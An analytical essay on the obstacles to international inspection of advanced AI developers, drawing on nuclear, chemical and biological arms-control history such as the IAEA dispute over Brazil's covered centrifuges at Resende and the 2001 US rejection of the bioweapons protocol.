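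The rule is crude because L differs so much between kinds of data. A report on an already-fixed flaw might have an L of 1, while a file of model weights might have an L of 50 or more, so a government that refuses to share everything may still agree to share the report. The rule also treats q as a known number, but no international body has inspected an advanced AI developer, so officials have no record of leaks from which to estimate it.

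### What other states can conclude from a refusal

Refusing inspection is normally some evidence of guilt, because a state with nothing to hide has less reason to refuse. That evidence weakens as more innocent states acquire real secrets.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 states receive a request for inspection, and 20 of them are violating the agreement. If 90% of the violators and 30% of the compliant states refuse, citing secrecy, then 18 violators and 24 compliant states refuse. The chance that a refusing state is a violator is 18 in 42, or about 43%, which is more than twice the 20% that other states would have assumed before asking.

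Now suppose national champions are common, and 95% of violators and 85% of compliant states plead secrecy. Then 19 violators and 68 compliant states refuse inspection. A refusing state has only about a 22% chance of being a violator, so other states learn almost nothing from a refusal. Far fewer inspections also take place, because only 13 of the 100 states accept them, compared with 58 at the lower rates.

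Greater secrecy makes it harder to punish a state for refusing inspection. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume a violation when one refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. With the higher rates of secrecy, that presumption would be wrong 78% of the time. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a violation in itself, so nobody would have to infer one. This is a better solution, but governments that expect to have secrets will probably demand a national security exception before they sign, which would bring the problem back.

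Misreading a state's refusal to allow inspection can contribute to war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, so he had good reason to keep inspectors away even with no weapons to find. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, say senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam could be protecting himself. This misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion.

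With AI, the opposite mistake may become more likely. If every government says its developers' data is a matter of national security, a violator can use the same excuse without raising as much suspicion, so a state has less to lose by refusing inspection. In terms of the simple rule, B falls while L rises, so when a few governments plead secrecy, it becomes easier for others to do the same.

### Who the inspectors report to

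States could try to avoid the problem by having a neutral body inspect everything and report only whether the inspected state has complied. Coe and Vaynman agree that this would work in principle, but both sides would have to trust the body. A state may fear that the inspectors will favour its rival and keep quiet about the rival's cheating, or that some of them secretly work for the rival.

Iraq again shows why this fear is reasonable. The UN commission that oversaw its disarmament in the 1990s was supposed to be neutral, but according to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. A Chinese official who refuses American inspectors can cite this case, while an American official can cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence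 work.

The more a government would lose from a leak, the fewer people it can allow to see the data. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, independently of the others. A government that tolerates a 40% chance of a leak could allow about 500 people to see it, but one that tolerates 4% could allow only about 40. Those 40 would have to include the translators, the technicians who maintain the computers and the officials who read the final report.

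Choosing inspectors from neutral countries would help less than it seems. Most people with experience of building the largest models have worked for American or Chinese companies, so a body that excluded both nationalities would lose much of the expertise it needs. Beijing would probably not regard a British inspector as neutral, because Britain and the United States share intelligence so closely. Other governments also favour their own AI companies. Canada's has invested in Cohere, for example, and a Canadian inspector could bring home a method that would be very valuable to that company.

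If an inspection body sent the data to someone else by mistake, the damage would be the same as from spying. A government can refuse access because it thinks the body is careless, without accusing anyone of disloyalty.

### Distillation

Inspectors could avoid seeing weights or code by only asking the model questions. But a government may regard even this as a loss, because the answers can be used to train another model. This technique, called distillation, is ordinary, and Google uses it to make its smaller Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. It has drawn American complaints when the two models belong to competitors.

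OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. In the most detailed of these reports, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions with its models. Toner thinks the evidence of distillation is strong, but she says that distillation can't copy a whole model and that public information doesn't show how much it has helped Chinese companies. It mostly provides training data, which lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of the work. She doubts that it is the main reason Chinese companies keep up.

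An inspection would need far fewer prompts than the number of interactions that Anthropic reported. For example, 50,000 prompts would be about 0.3% of that number. But the answers might be unusually valuable. To find out whether a model can break into software, inspectors need to test its full ability, perhaps without the safeguards that block such requests from customers. The record would then contain worked examples of a skill that the company won't sell to anyone. If the inspectors took only the scores and left the answers with the company, a rival would have very little to train on, but other states would have to trust that the scores had been reported honestly.

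Toner also warns companies not to use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risks. She lists information worth sharing, such as safety test results and the developer's reasons for thinking its precautions are enough, and says it overlaps very little with the trade secrets competitors want. This is convincing for oversight within the United States, her subject. But she suggests sending results about cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear weapons directly to the US government, because they concern national security. Those are the results an international body would most want and a government has most reason to keep secret.

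### Why state control could make inspection easier

A private company often has more reason than its government to refuse an inspection, because the company would suffer from a leak while most of the benefit of a calmer relationship with a rival goes to other people. Suppose a company would lose 5 from a leak, and the inspection has a total benefit of 2, of which the company receives 0.2. The company will refuse if the chance of a leak is above 4%, although the country as a whole would be better off accepting any chance up to 40%. A government with enough control could overrule the company.

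In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders overruled their own military, which had long resisted inspections. They agreed to let the United States inspect missile sites as part of a treaty to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman report that the leaders decided the military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Inspections would embarrass it but hardly affect the balance of power. Companies also have embarrassing things to hide, such as poor security or exaggerated claims about a product. A government that knows a company well can tell such embarrassments from real secrets much better than a foreign inspector can.

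A government can also bargain for something in return for allowing inspection. OpenAI can't get access to DeepSeek's unreleased models by opening its own files, because DeepSeek's government would have to agree. The two governments could exchange inspections, which would increase the benefit to both. Governments can also offer concessions on unrelated matters, such as tariffs or chips.

Both governments have some power to compel disclosure. In China, a treaty that approved a specific transfer of data would remove much of the legal risk that now makes a company and its engineers cautious. In the United States, a 2023 order by President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety test results to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sending those results to an international body would have required a separate decision.

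State control over an AI developer helps inspection only if the government wants it, because officials can also refuse on the company's behalf. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models showed how quickly American officials can cut off foreigners. Control also makes the evidence less believable, because a government that can order a company to open its files can order it to prepare false ones. Baker and colleagues suggest interviews and whistleblower programmes to catch such deception, but note that the success of these methods depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Engineers who already need official permission to travel are unlikely to report their own government.

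State control probably helps inspection most when a government has already decided to make a deal and a company is blocking it. It doesn't seem to make the government more likely to want a deal.

### What open-weight releases leave out

Chinese developers have published the weights of many models that American companies would have kept private. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 and published an account of the model's training in *Nature* that September. The openness of China's most celebrated AI company suggests that closeness to the state does not always lead to secrecy.

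But a release leaves out most of what an inspector would want to check. Toner divides AI trade secrets into the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware behind them. Publishing weights gives away the model. DeepSeek didn't publish R1's training data, and a paper about a method doesn't include the failed experiments or everything the engineers learned. Weights also don't show which chips the company used, how its internal tests went, or whether it has a more capable model that it hasn't released.

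More generally, these releases are limited evidence that China would allow inspection. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state already reveals anything it would benefit from revealing, with or without an agreement. A Chinese company can gain users, reputation and outside improvements by publishing its weights, and it loses less by doing so if better models exist elsewhere. The company chooses which file to publish and when, but under an inspection agreement the inspectors would choose what to look at, including files the company had decided to keep private.

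Future releases could still provide useful evidence. If a Chinese company overtook its American competitors and kept publishing its best model, its government would be less worried about leaks than this argument assumes. If the company published only older models once it was ahead, its earlier openness would look more like a strategy for catching up.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in autumn 2026

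On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

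In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that their interests would not always coincide, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing practices is much easier than sharing results, because an American official could explain how to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks without revealing how any American model performed.

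Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, citing the Chinese state news agency, reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" in his speech to the summit. He accepted that AI had some bad elements that needed watching.

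The contrast between the two men is smaller than these speeches suggest. Xi's call included no offer to open Chinese laboratories. Around the same time, Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He seems to object more to rules made by an international organisation than to an understanding with Xi. That objection would still rule out the kind of body that Finland and Norway have proposed.

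On 20 November Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it or which operations would count as major military actions. Unless they agree on monitoring, each side would have to trust the other to comply.

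The Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. In the same week, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

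These agreements do not require either side to show the other any developer data. The sender chooses what goes through the incident channel, and officials can exchange testing methods without naming a model. One would expect such terms if both governments were protecting secrets, but also if neither wanted any limits on its own AI and both were happy to make promises that required little of them.

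### Is secrecy the cause, or rivalry?

Rivalry could explain both the secrecy and the reluctance to allow inspection. A government that fears losing a race supports its leading companies, protects their methods and avoids agreements that might slow them down. Secrecy and refusals to allow inspection would then appear together even if neither caused the other. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, adds that policies favouring a country's own AI companies could themselves reduce trust between nations.

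Sceptics of arms control have long blamed its failures mainly on rivalry. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more mildly that the risk of espionage matters only once both sides are open to a deal. States may also negotiate to gain an advantage over the other side, which Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, lists as one purpose of negotiations, alongside disarmament and stability. In that case, their complaints about secrecy could be a bargaining tactic.

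In the simple rule, secrecy affects the chance of a leak and the size of the loss. Rivalry can also increase the loss, but it separately affects the benefit of inspection, B. A government that expects to win the race and keep the prize may see no benefit in inspections that could lead to limits. If B is zero or less, making leaks rarer won't persuade it to allow inspection.

Daley thinks there is a real possibility that a large lead in AI would give a country a lasting and decisive advantage. The country that was behind might then welcome monitoring, but the leader would have little reason to join. Frudd quotes Trump, who prefers the term "SI" for AI, as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent as saying that the United States is ahead and must stay ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told AFP that confidence in the American lead makes Trump more willing to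 hold talks, but Chan still considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A government that is ahead may be willing to talk but unwilling to be inspected.

Coe and Vaynman would answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it through an agreement, which could leave the leader ahead and save both sides the expense of racing. But their model assumes that both states know the costs, the chances of success and what each would gain from new weapons. Nobody knows what a six-month lead in AI is worth or whether it would last. Two governments with very different guesses may not find a bargain that both consider fair, even with perfect inspections. Daley therefore starts with a smaller agreement, in which the two sides only warn each other about large training runs and can keep developing AI. He thinks this is most plausible when neither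 side is sure that a lead will last.

History is better evidence for the role of secrecy than the speeches of 2026 are. In the 1920s and early 1930s, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit air and land forces. Everyone could see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required inspections, which Britain and the United States didn't want. Rivalry alone can't easily explain why the same countries agreed on one kind of weapon and not another. The United States and the Soviet Union also failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear missiles in 1964, but reached a similar agreement in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos.

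The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is less clear-cut because the rivalry was changing at the same time as the inspection terms. American negotiators replaced a demand for inspections "anytime anywhere" with a narrower plan before the treaty, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. If a new American or Chinese leader accepted inspections that the previous one had rejected, and the risk of leaks had not changed, politics would be a better explanation than secrecy.

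If secrecy is the main obstacle to AI inspection, governments should be willing to share their total computing power but not their training methods. Refusing to share even the total would suggest that they don't want an inspection agreement. Refusing an inspection with almost no chance of a leak would be even stronger evidence of this.

Researchers could also compare companies in the same country. Suppose Washington let foreign inspectors test a model from a developer with no secret government work, but not a similar model that the Pentagon used. The rivalry with China would be the same for both companies, so the difference would have to come from their ties to the state.

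The June directive shut out foreign staff at the UK AI Security Institute, even though the United States and Britain aren't rivals over AI in the way that the United States and China are. Controls can therefore block inspectors from a friendly country. Rivalry may still be the original cause, since the letter mentioned the danger of Chinese and Russian military intelligence getting the models.

A government that simply doesn't want limits has good reason to say in public that it is protecting secrets. Private records would be the best evidence of its motives, but they usually become public too late. Coe and Vaynman could read British cabinet papers and captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, in which officials explained what they really feared.

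On the evidence so far, rivalry looks like a bigger obstacle to limits on AI than secrecy. Trump's public objections were about regulation and lost value, and the accounts of Shenzhen include no requests for inspections. Secrecy would matter more if the two governments wanted an agreement they could check.

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, described a case in which AI agents break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without anyone ordering an attack. He thought it unclear how one government would convince the other that it was an accident. The developer's logs would be the most convincing evidence. Officials could decide fairly quickly whether to send them if the company did no secret work, but if an intelligence agency also used the system, someone would first have to check the logs for secrets while the other government was still deciding whether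 it was under attack.

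## How weapons inspectors dealt with secrets that were both commercial and military

In early 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a uranium enrichment plant at Resende and refused to show international inspectors the machines inside. Officials said the design was an industrial secret, and Brazil hoped to sell enriched uranium abroad one day. The design also had military value, because the navy had developed it and wanted fuel for a nuclear submarine. The inspectors had to check, without learning the design, that Brazil was keeping its promise not to build nuclear weapons.

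### The covered centrifuges at Resende

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Brazil's power stations need about 3.5% to 5%, while a bomb typically needs 90% or more. A centrifuge enriches uranium gas slightly by spinning it, so operators pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade to enrich it further. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect these machines.

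Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that a state-owned company, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil, hired the navy to build the enrichment plant in 2000. Brazil said its centrifuges had a commercial advantage because they used two magnetic bearings instead of one. Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* reports a claim that they were 25% more efficient than existing machines, while the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites* gives a figure of up to 30%. Outsiders couldn't check either number because Brazil kept the plant's efficiency secret.

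When IAEA inspectors visited Brazil's enrichment plant in February and March 2004, panels hid both the centrifuge casings and the rotors spinning inside them. Brazil's refusal to show the centrifuges became public in April. In a statement published by Agência Brasil (2004), the foreign ministry said it wanted inspectors to have effective control of the nuclear material while protecting Brazil's technological secrets and commercial interests. Brazil offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, as well as the area around it. Temporary covers might have been simpler, but staff would have had only two hours to put them up before an inspection, which Brazil reportedly thought was too little time.

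Brazil and the IAEA could both cite the same treaty. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina had agreed to inspections by the IAEA and by ABACC, an agency the two countries had set up to check each other's nuclear material. As Morrison explains, the agreement required the IAEA to protect technological secrets and ask for no more information than it needed. But it also gave the IAEA the right and duty to do what was necessary to verify that the nuclear work was peaceful. ABACC had accepted Brazil's proposed procedures by April, but the IAEA still wanted to see the centrifuges.

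Three IAEA officials returned on 19 October. They saw the pipes and valves, but panels still hid other parts (Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*). Inspectors came again from 16 to 18 November. On 25 November the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle that he said would allow "credible inspections" and protect Brazil's commercial interests (Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*).

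The terms are confidential, but several details came out. Brazil agreed to make the panels smaller and to allow more surveillance where gas enters and leaves the cascades. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later parts. The redesign was presumably meant to hide the bearings inside the machine so that inspectors could see the rest of it.

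The plant opened in May 2006, and inspections in Brazil have continued. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes joint inspections with the IAEA in Brazil and Argentina, some of them unannounced. In 2025 ABACC held a course for inspectors from both agencies on the procedures at Brazil's enrichment plants.

Critics thought the IAEA had conceded too much. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, argued before the compromise that a screen could hide pipes from a second, undeclared supply of uranium. Brazil could then stockpile enriched uranium while inspectors thought the plant was inefficient. The article found little evidence that Brazil wanted a bomb, but estimated that the plant would soon be able to make enough material for five or six bombs a year. Iran was also building an enrichment plant and could demand the same treatment. Wolfsthal and Williams (2004), in *Brazil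 Tests Bush Policies on Proliferation*, shared this worry, pointed out that the IAEA already inspected ten other centrifuge plants, and criticised the US government for leaving the dispute to Brazil and the agency.

The *Science* article also cast doubt on whether Brazil was protecting an invention. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert whom Germany wanted to prosecute for selling blueprints to Iraq. The article cited evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Inspectors who saw the machines might have recognised a design from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. While the panels stayed up, inspectors could not tell whether Brazil was hiding an invention or a stolen design.

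### What the uranium accounts could show

Inspectors can learn a lot about an enrichment plant without seeing its centrifuges, because uranium doesn't disappear inside them. Everything that goes in must come out as enriched product or waste, or stay in the plant. The IAEA therefore keeps accounts. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of the Effectiveness of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, give the formula for material unaccounted for, or MUF:

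MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what arrives, Y is what leaves, and PE is the stock at the end. For example, if a plant starts with 1,000 kg, receives 10,000 kg, ships 9,980 kg and ends with 1,000 kg, 20 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors must decide whether someone took it or the measurements were slightly wrong.

The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 0.2% in these accounts. For the smallest plant that Boyer and colleagues consider, this comes to 13 kg of uranium-235 a year. That is 18% of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For their largest plant the error is 236 kg, or more than three significant quantities. An operator of a very large plant could therefore hide a theft within the normal error.

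Resende was much smaller. The *Science* article projected that it would reach about two-fifths of the capacity of that smallest plant by 2014. If the error shrinks in proportion, it would be about 5 kg a year, or 7% of a significant quantity. This rough calculation suggests that the accounts would have revealed a bomb's worth of missing declared uranium fairly reliably, although the article warned that the amount unaccounted for at Resende could be considerable. Brazil had also argued that the IAEA had for years inspected a pilot plant where the navy covered its centrifuges. Critics replied that the pilot plant was too small to be a useful precedent. The comparison with larger plants shows that they were right to care about size, even if Resende was still small enough for good accounts.

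Inspectors cannot detect a hidden supply of uranium from the accounts alone. Suppose an operator secretly feeds in an extra 1,000 kg and removes the resulting product and waste through pipes that inspectors don't know about. The records of uranium entering and leaving the plant both omit the same 1,000 kg, so the calculation gives the same answer. Inspectors could compare the plant's output with what its centrifuges ought to produce, but they would need to know how efficient the centrifuges are, which was one of the things Brazil was hiding.

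This helps explain the November compromise. A second supply would need its own pipes, so seeing the pipes and valves helps inspectors rule it out. The bearings matter to a competitor but reveal almost nothing about where the uranium goes. If inspectors could follow every pipe, Brazil gave them the access they needed while still hiding what a rival manufacturer would want to see. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether inspectors could follow every pipe.

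### Why six other countries let inspectors in

European operators had once refused inspectors too. *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, from the American government laboratory PNNL, includes an interview with an IAEA negotiator who recalled sending an inspector to Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, where the operator wouldn't let him in. The negotiator said the agency could not give assurances from outside the plant that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared.

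The dispute led to the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which began in November 1980. Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia took part, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. After two and a half years they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls, according to Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. Inspectors may ask to enter without warning, but only a limited number of times a year. The operator then has two hours to let them in, enough time to cover sensitive parts but probably not enough to rebuild a cascade that has been making bomb fuel.

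The participants had considered keeping inspectors further away. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), a US paper for the project, started with 290 combinations of instruments, locations and rules for a plant in Ohio and narrowed them to ten. In one arrangement, plant staff would carry sealed radiation detectors through the hall while the inspector waited outside. The inspector would have needed some way to confirm where each detector was and whether staff had used it correctly. Gordon and colleagues called this arrangement the most technologically difficult and thought it might not be practicable.

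All six countries already had centrifuge technology, so each had less to fear from the others than a country with the only working design would. Three of them shared Urenco's technology and had little to hide from each other. The six countries' designs weren't identical, though, and American centrifuges were far larger than European ones. Each country would also gain access to information about the others' plants in return for opening its own, which probably mattered just as much. Britain and the United States, which had nuclear weapons and were under no treaty obligation to accept inspection, also promised to use the new approach at their centrifuge plants, so no company would lose an advantage by opening its halls while its competitors kept theirs closed. All six also wanted to keep centrifuge technology from spreading, and common limits on what inspectors saw helped with that.

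Even so, the negotiation was difficult. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) found from released government documents that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, had already delayed a common approach for more than a decade. The three Urenco countries then argued with each other during the project. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for Almelo.

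Brazil, by contrast, had taken no part in writing the approach. In 2004 it claimed its design was better than anyone else's, and the established producers were its future competitors. The United States was also proposing that countries without working enrichment plants should never get them, which made Brazilian officials suspicious of demands for openness.

Boyer and colleagues note that the Hexapartite approach also did not address undeclared feed, the hidden supply of uranium that critics feared at Resende. The IAEA later added random inspections and a "mailbox" system, in which operators record their activities in advance so that inspectors can arrive unexpectedly and check the entries. Brazil's critics were therefore comparing Resende with a standard that once had a similar gap, although Hexapartite inspectors could enter the halls and so had a better chance of noticing extra pipes.

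### Managed access and the national-security exclusion

Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and look for activities a state hasn't declared. Its rules on managed access let a state ask the agency to limit what inspectors see, to protect commercially sensitive information or information that could help others build nuclear weapons. Site staff might cover equipment, switch off screens or choose the inspectors' route. In the preamble to Britain's protocol, published by the UK government (2018), the parties recall that the agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets.

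These limits must not stop the agency from doing what it must to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on. If a covered machine keeps inspectors from answering their question, the state has to help them find another way. The state doesn't need to prove whether the secret is mainly commercial or mainly military, because the protocol protects both kinds in the same way. This suits a plant like Resende, where a single bearing could be both a commercial and a military secret.

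The American version of the protocol, in force since 2009, adds a national-security exclusion, which lets the United States keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance and from the locations and information associated with them. The IAEA can't overrule a US decision to use it. The exclusion is more restrictive than managed access, which still lets inspectors answer their question, because it may prevent them from pursuing the question at all.

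The national security exclusion does limited harm to nuclear inspections. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, so nobody sends inspectors there to find out whether it has built a bomb. It accepted the protocol largely to encourage other countries to do the same and to show that its companies would share the burden of inspection. An international AI body, by contrast, would most need to examine models from the United States and China, and a similar exclusion could cover almost every model that matters.

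Other countries also notice the exclusion the United States keeps for itself. Squassoni and Fite reported comments from Brazilians that any protocol Brazil signed would have a similar exclusion, and thought such comments might further reduce confidence in Brazil. In a non-nuclear state, an exclusion could hide what inspectors are looking for. Brazil eventually declined the protocol altogether. According to *Industrial property rights and sovereignty*, a Brazilian decree of December 2008 ruled out additions to the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament.

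### The collapse of the biological weapons talks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but doesn't provide for inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations, site visits and investigations. By 2001 they had a 218-page draft. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not support it, even with changes, because it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001)).

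American drug companies had long been uneasy about the talks. Their trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits and wanted inspections only after a specific accusation. It also wanted companies to have the final say on what was confidential. The companies were particularly worried about samples, because a drug company may spend years developing a strain of microbe, and a thief who takes a few living cells can grow more. Mahley raised some less obvious risks. A factory's capacity can show a competitor how large the company thinks its market is, and the arrangement of the equipment can show how it keeps costs down. Even if a company covered its most sensitive equipment, it couldn't be sure what inspectors might infer from these details. If it covered a lot, a competitor or hostile government might accuse it of hiding weapons work.

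Mahley also argued that the visits wouldn't catch anyone. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory or factory could do some weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of relevant sites. Inspectors could visit only a few, and most visits would be in countries that were unlikely to be cheating. The US government had concluded that even the most intrusive visits would not produce accurate and complete information.

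The military objection concerned biodefence, or research into protection against biological attack. Mahley said the United States had the most extensive programme that any negotiating country had described, and therefore the most to lose. Members would reveal the weaknesses of their defences if they had to declare all such work, but if they could leave some out, a country could hide a weapons programme in the part it didn't declare.

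In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment. Officials said the work was defensive, but an inspector who found either project might have doubted that.

The decision angered many of the other negotiators. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, note that more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries had just supported the draft as the basis for a final agreement. The United States had itself joined NATO statements in 1999 and 2000 calling for a binding protocol. Pearson and colleagues called the American objections illogical and said that several had no basis in the text. They also thought Mahley had judged the protocol by too high a standard, since it would work alongside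 export controls, medical defences and the threat of retaliation to make a weapons programme seem not worth the risk, and did not have to catch every violator by itself. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told Congress that the draft was clearly imperfect but that completing it would still improve American security (USINFO (2001)).

Mahley claimed that the visits would reveal too much and find too little, and both could be true. A visitor to a vaccine factory could learn its capacity and layout in an afternoon without learning what its tanks contained the month before. Pearson and colleagues have a better case than Mahley on what should have followed, because the negotiators could have kept working on the draft if it was too weak or too intrusive. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, calls the announcement a "double rejection" because the United States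 rejected both the draft and further negotiation of an agreement of this kind.

It is hard to say how much the companies influenced the outcome. The government had its own reasons to protect biodefence, and protecting commercial secrets was a more respectable reason to object than hiding military research. Commercial secrecy also divided the negotiators. Mahley quoted another delegation that wanted to delete the protection for business information because only a few advanced countries cared about it. An international body for AI could face a similar split, since most of its members would have no leading developer to protect.

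### Why the chemical industry accepted inspections

Chemical companies also have valuable secrets, but they supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. They had helped shape its inspection rules, and several governments had tested inspections at working factories before the text was final. The companies also wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons and avoid the convention's restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out.

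A separate annex to the convention protects confidential information. The inspection organisation may ask only for the minimum it needs and must control who can see it. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The head of the organisation can remove the legal immunity of anyone who leaks information. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the organisation itself. The IAEA protects confidential information too, but the annex gave companies a much clearer idea of what would happen after a breach.

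The rules for visits are also fairly narrow. Under the treaty text on Acts Online, inspections of lower-risk chemical plants last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend them. Inspectors can see records if the host state agrees that this will help. They can also take samples to check for undeclared chemicals on the treaty's lists. A test can detect these chemicals without revealing the temperature, catalyst or sequence of steps that makes a process profitable.

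More serious visits, called challenge inspections, can take place when one member accuses another of cheating. American officials accompany the inspectors at all times, and the host team decides how much of the site an observer from the accusing country may see, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006). If a company refuses to cooperate, the government can obtain a criminal warrant, as the bureau explains. Even a willing company may not reveal technology covered by military export controls without the government's permission, according to a copy of the American rules from GlobalSpec.

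The United States kept further protections for itself. Its 1998 law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. These conditions resemble the nuclear exclusion and could set a bad example. They have mattered less than they might have because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. In practice, industry accepted routine inspections, which are less intrusive but less likely to uncover a determined cheat.

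Mahley explained why the chemical rules did not suit biology. Dangerous chemical ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of factories with recognisable equipment. States can declare these factories, and inspectors can visit them regularly. An undeclared factory would look suspicious for that reason alone.

### What made inspection possible, and where AI differs

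Military involvement did not by itself prevent inspection. Brazil's navy designed the centrifuges at Resende, but the inspectors wanted to know where the uranium went, so Brazil could show them that while keeping secret how the machines worked. In biodefence, the secret work could itself look very much like the violation. If a government had built a germ bomb for research, showing it to inspectors would hardly prove that the government wasn't making germ weapons.

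Whether an AI inspection exposes secrets could depend on what it checks. If a treaty limits the computing power used in training, inspectors may be able to check the total without learning the training method, just as they can weigh uranium without seeing the centrifuge bearings. But if they want to know whether a model can hack into power stations, the answer is itself secret. Covering part of the equipment wouldn't protect it, although researchers have proposed AI versions of managed access that limit how much detail leaves the building.

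Refusing inspection also has to have consequences for the state that refuses. Brazil had already joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had to agree on inspections before it could put uranium into the plant, so every month of argument delayed a project on which it had spent heavily. In 2001 the United States could reject the biological protocol and carry on as before. An AI developer today is much closer to the American position, because it can train and sell a model without approval from an international body. A treaty that required inspection before release would change this, but governments would have to accept it first.

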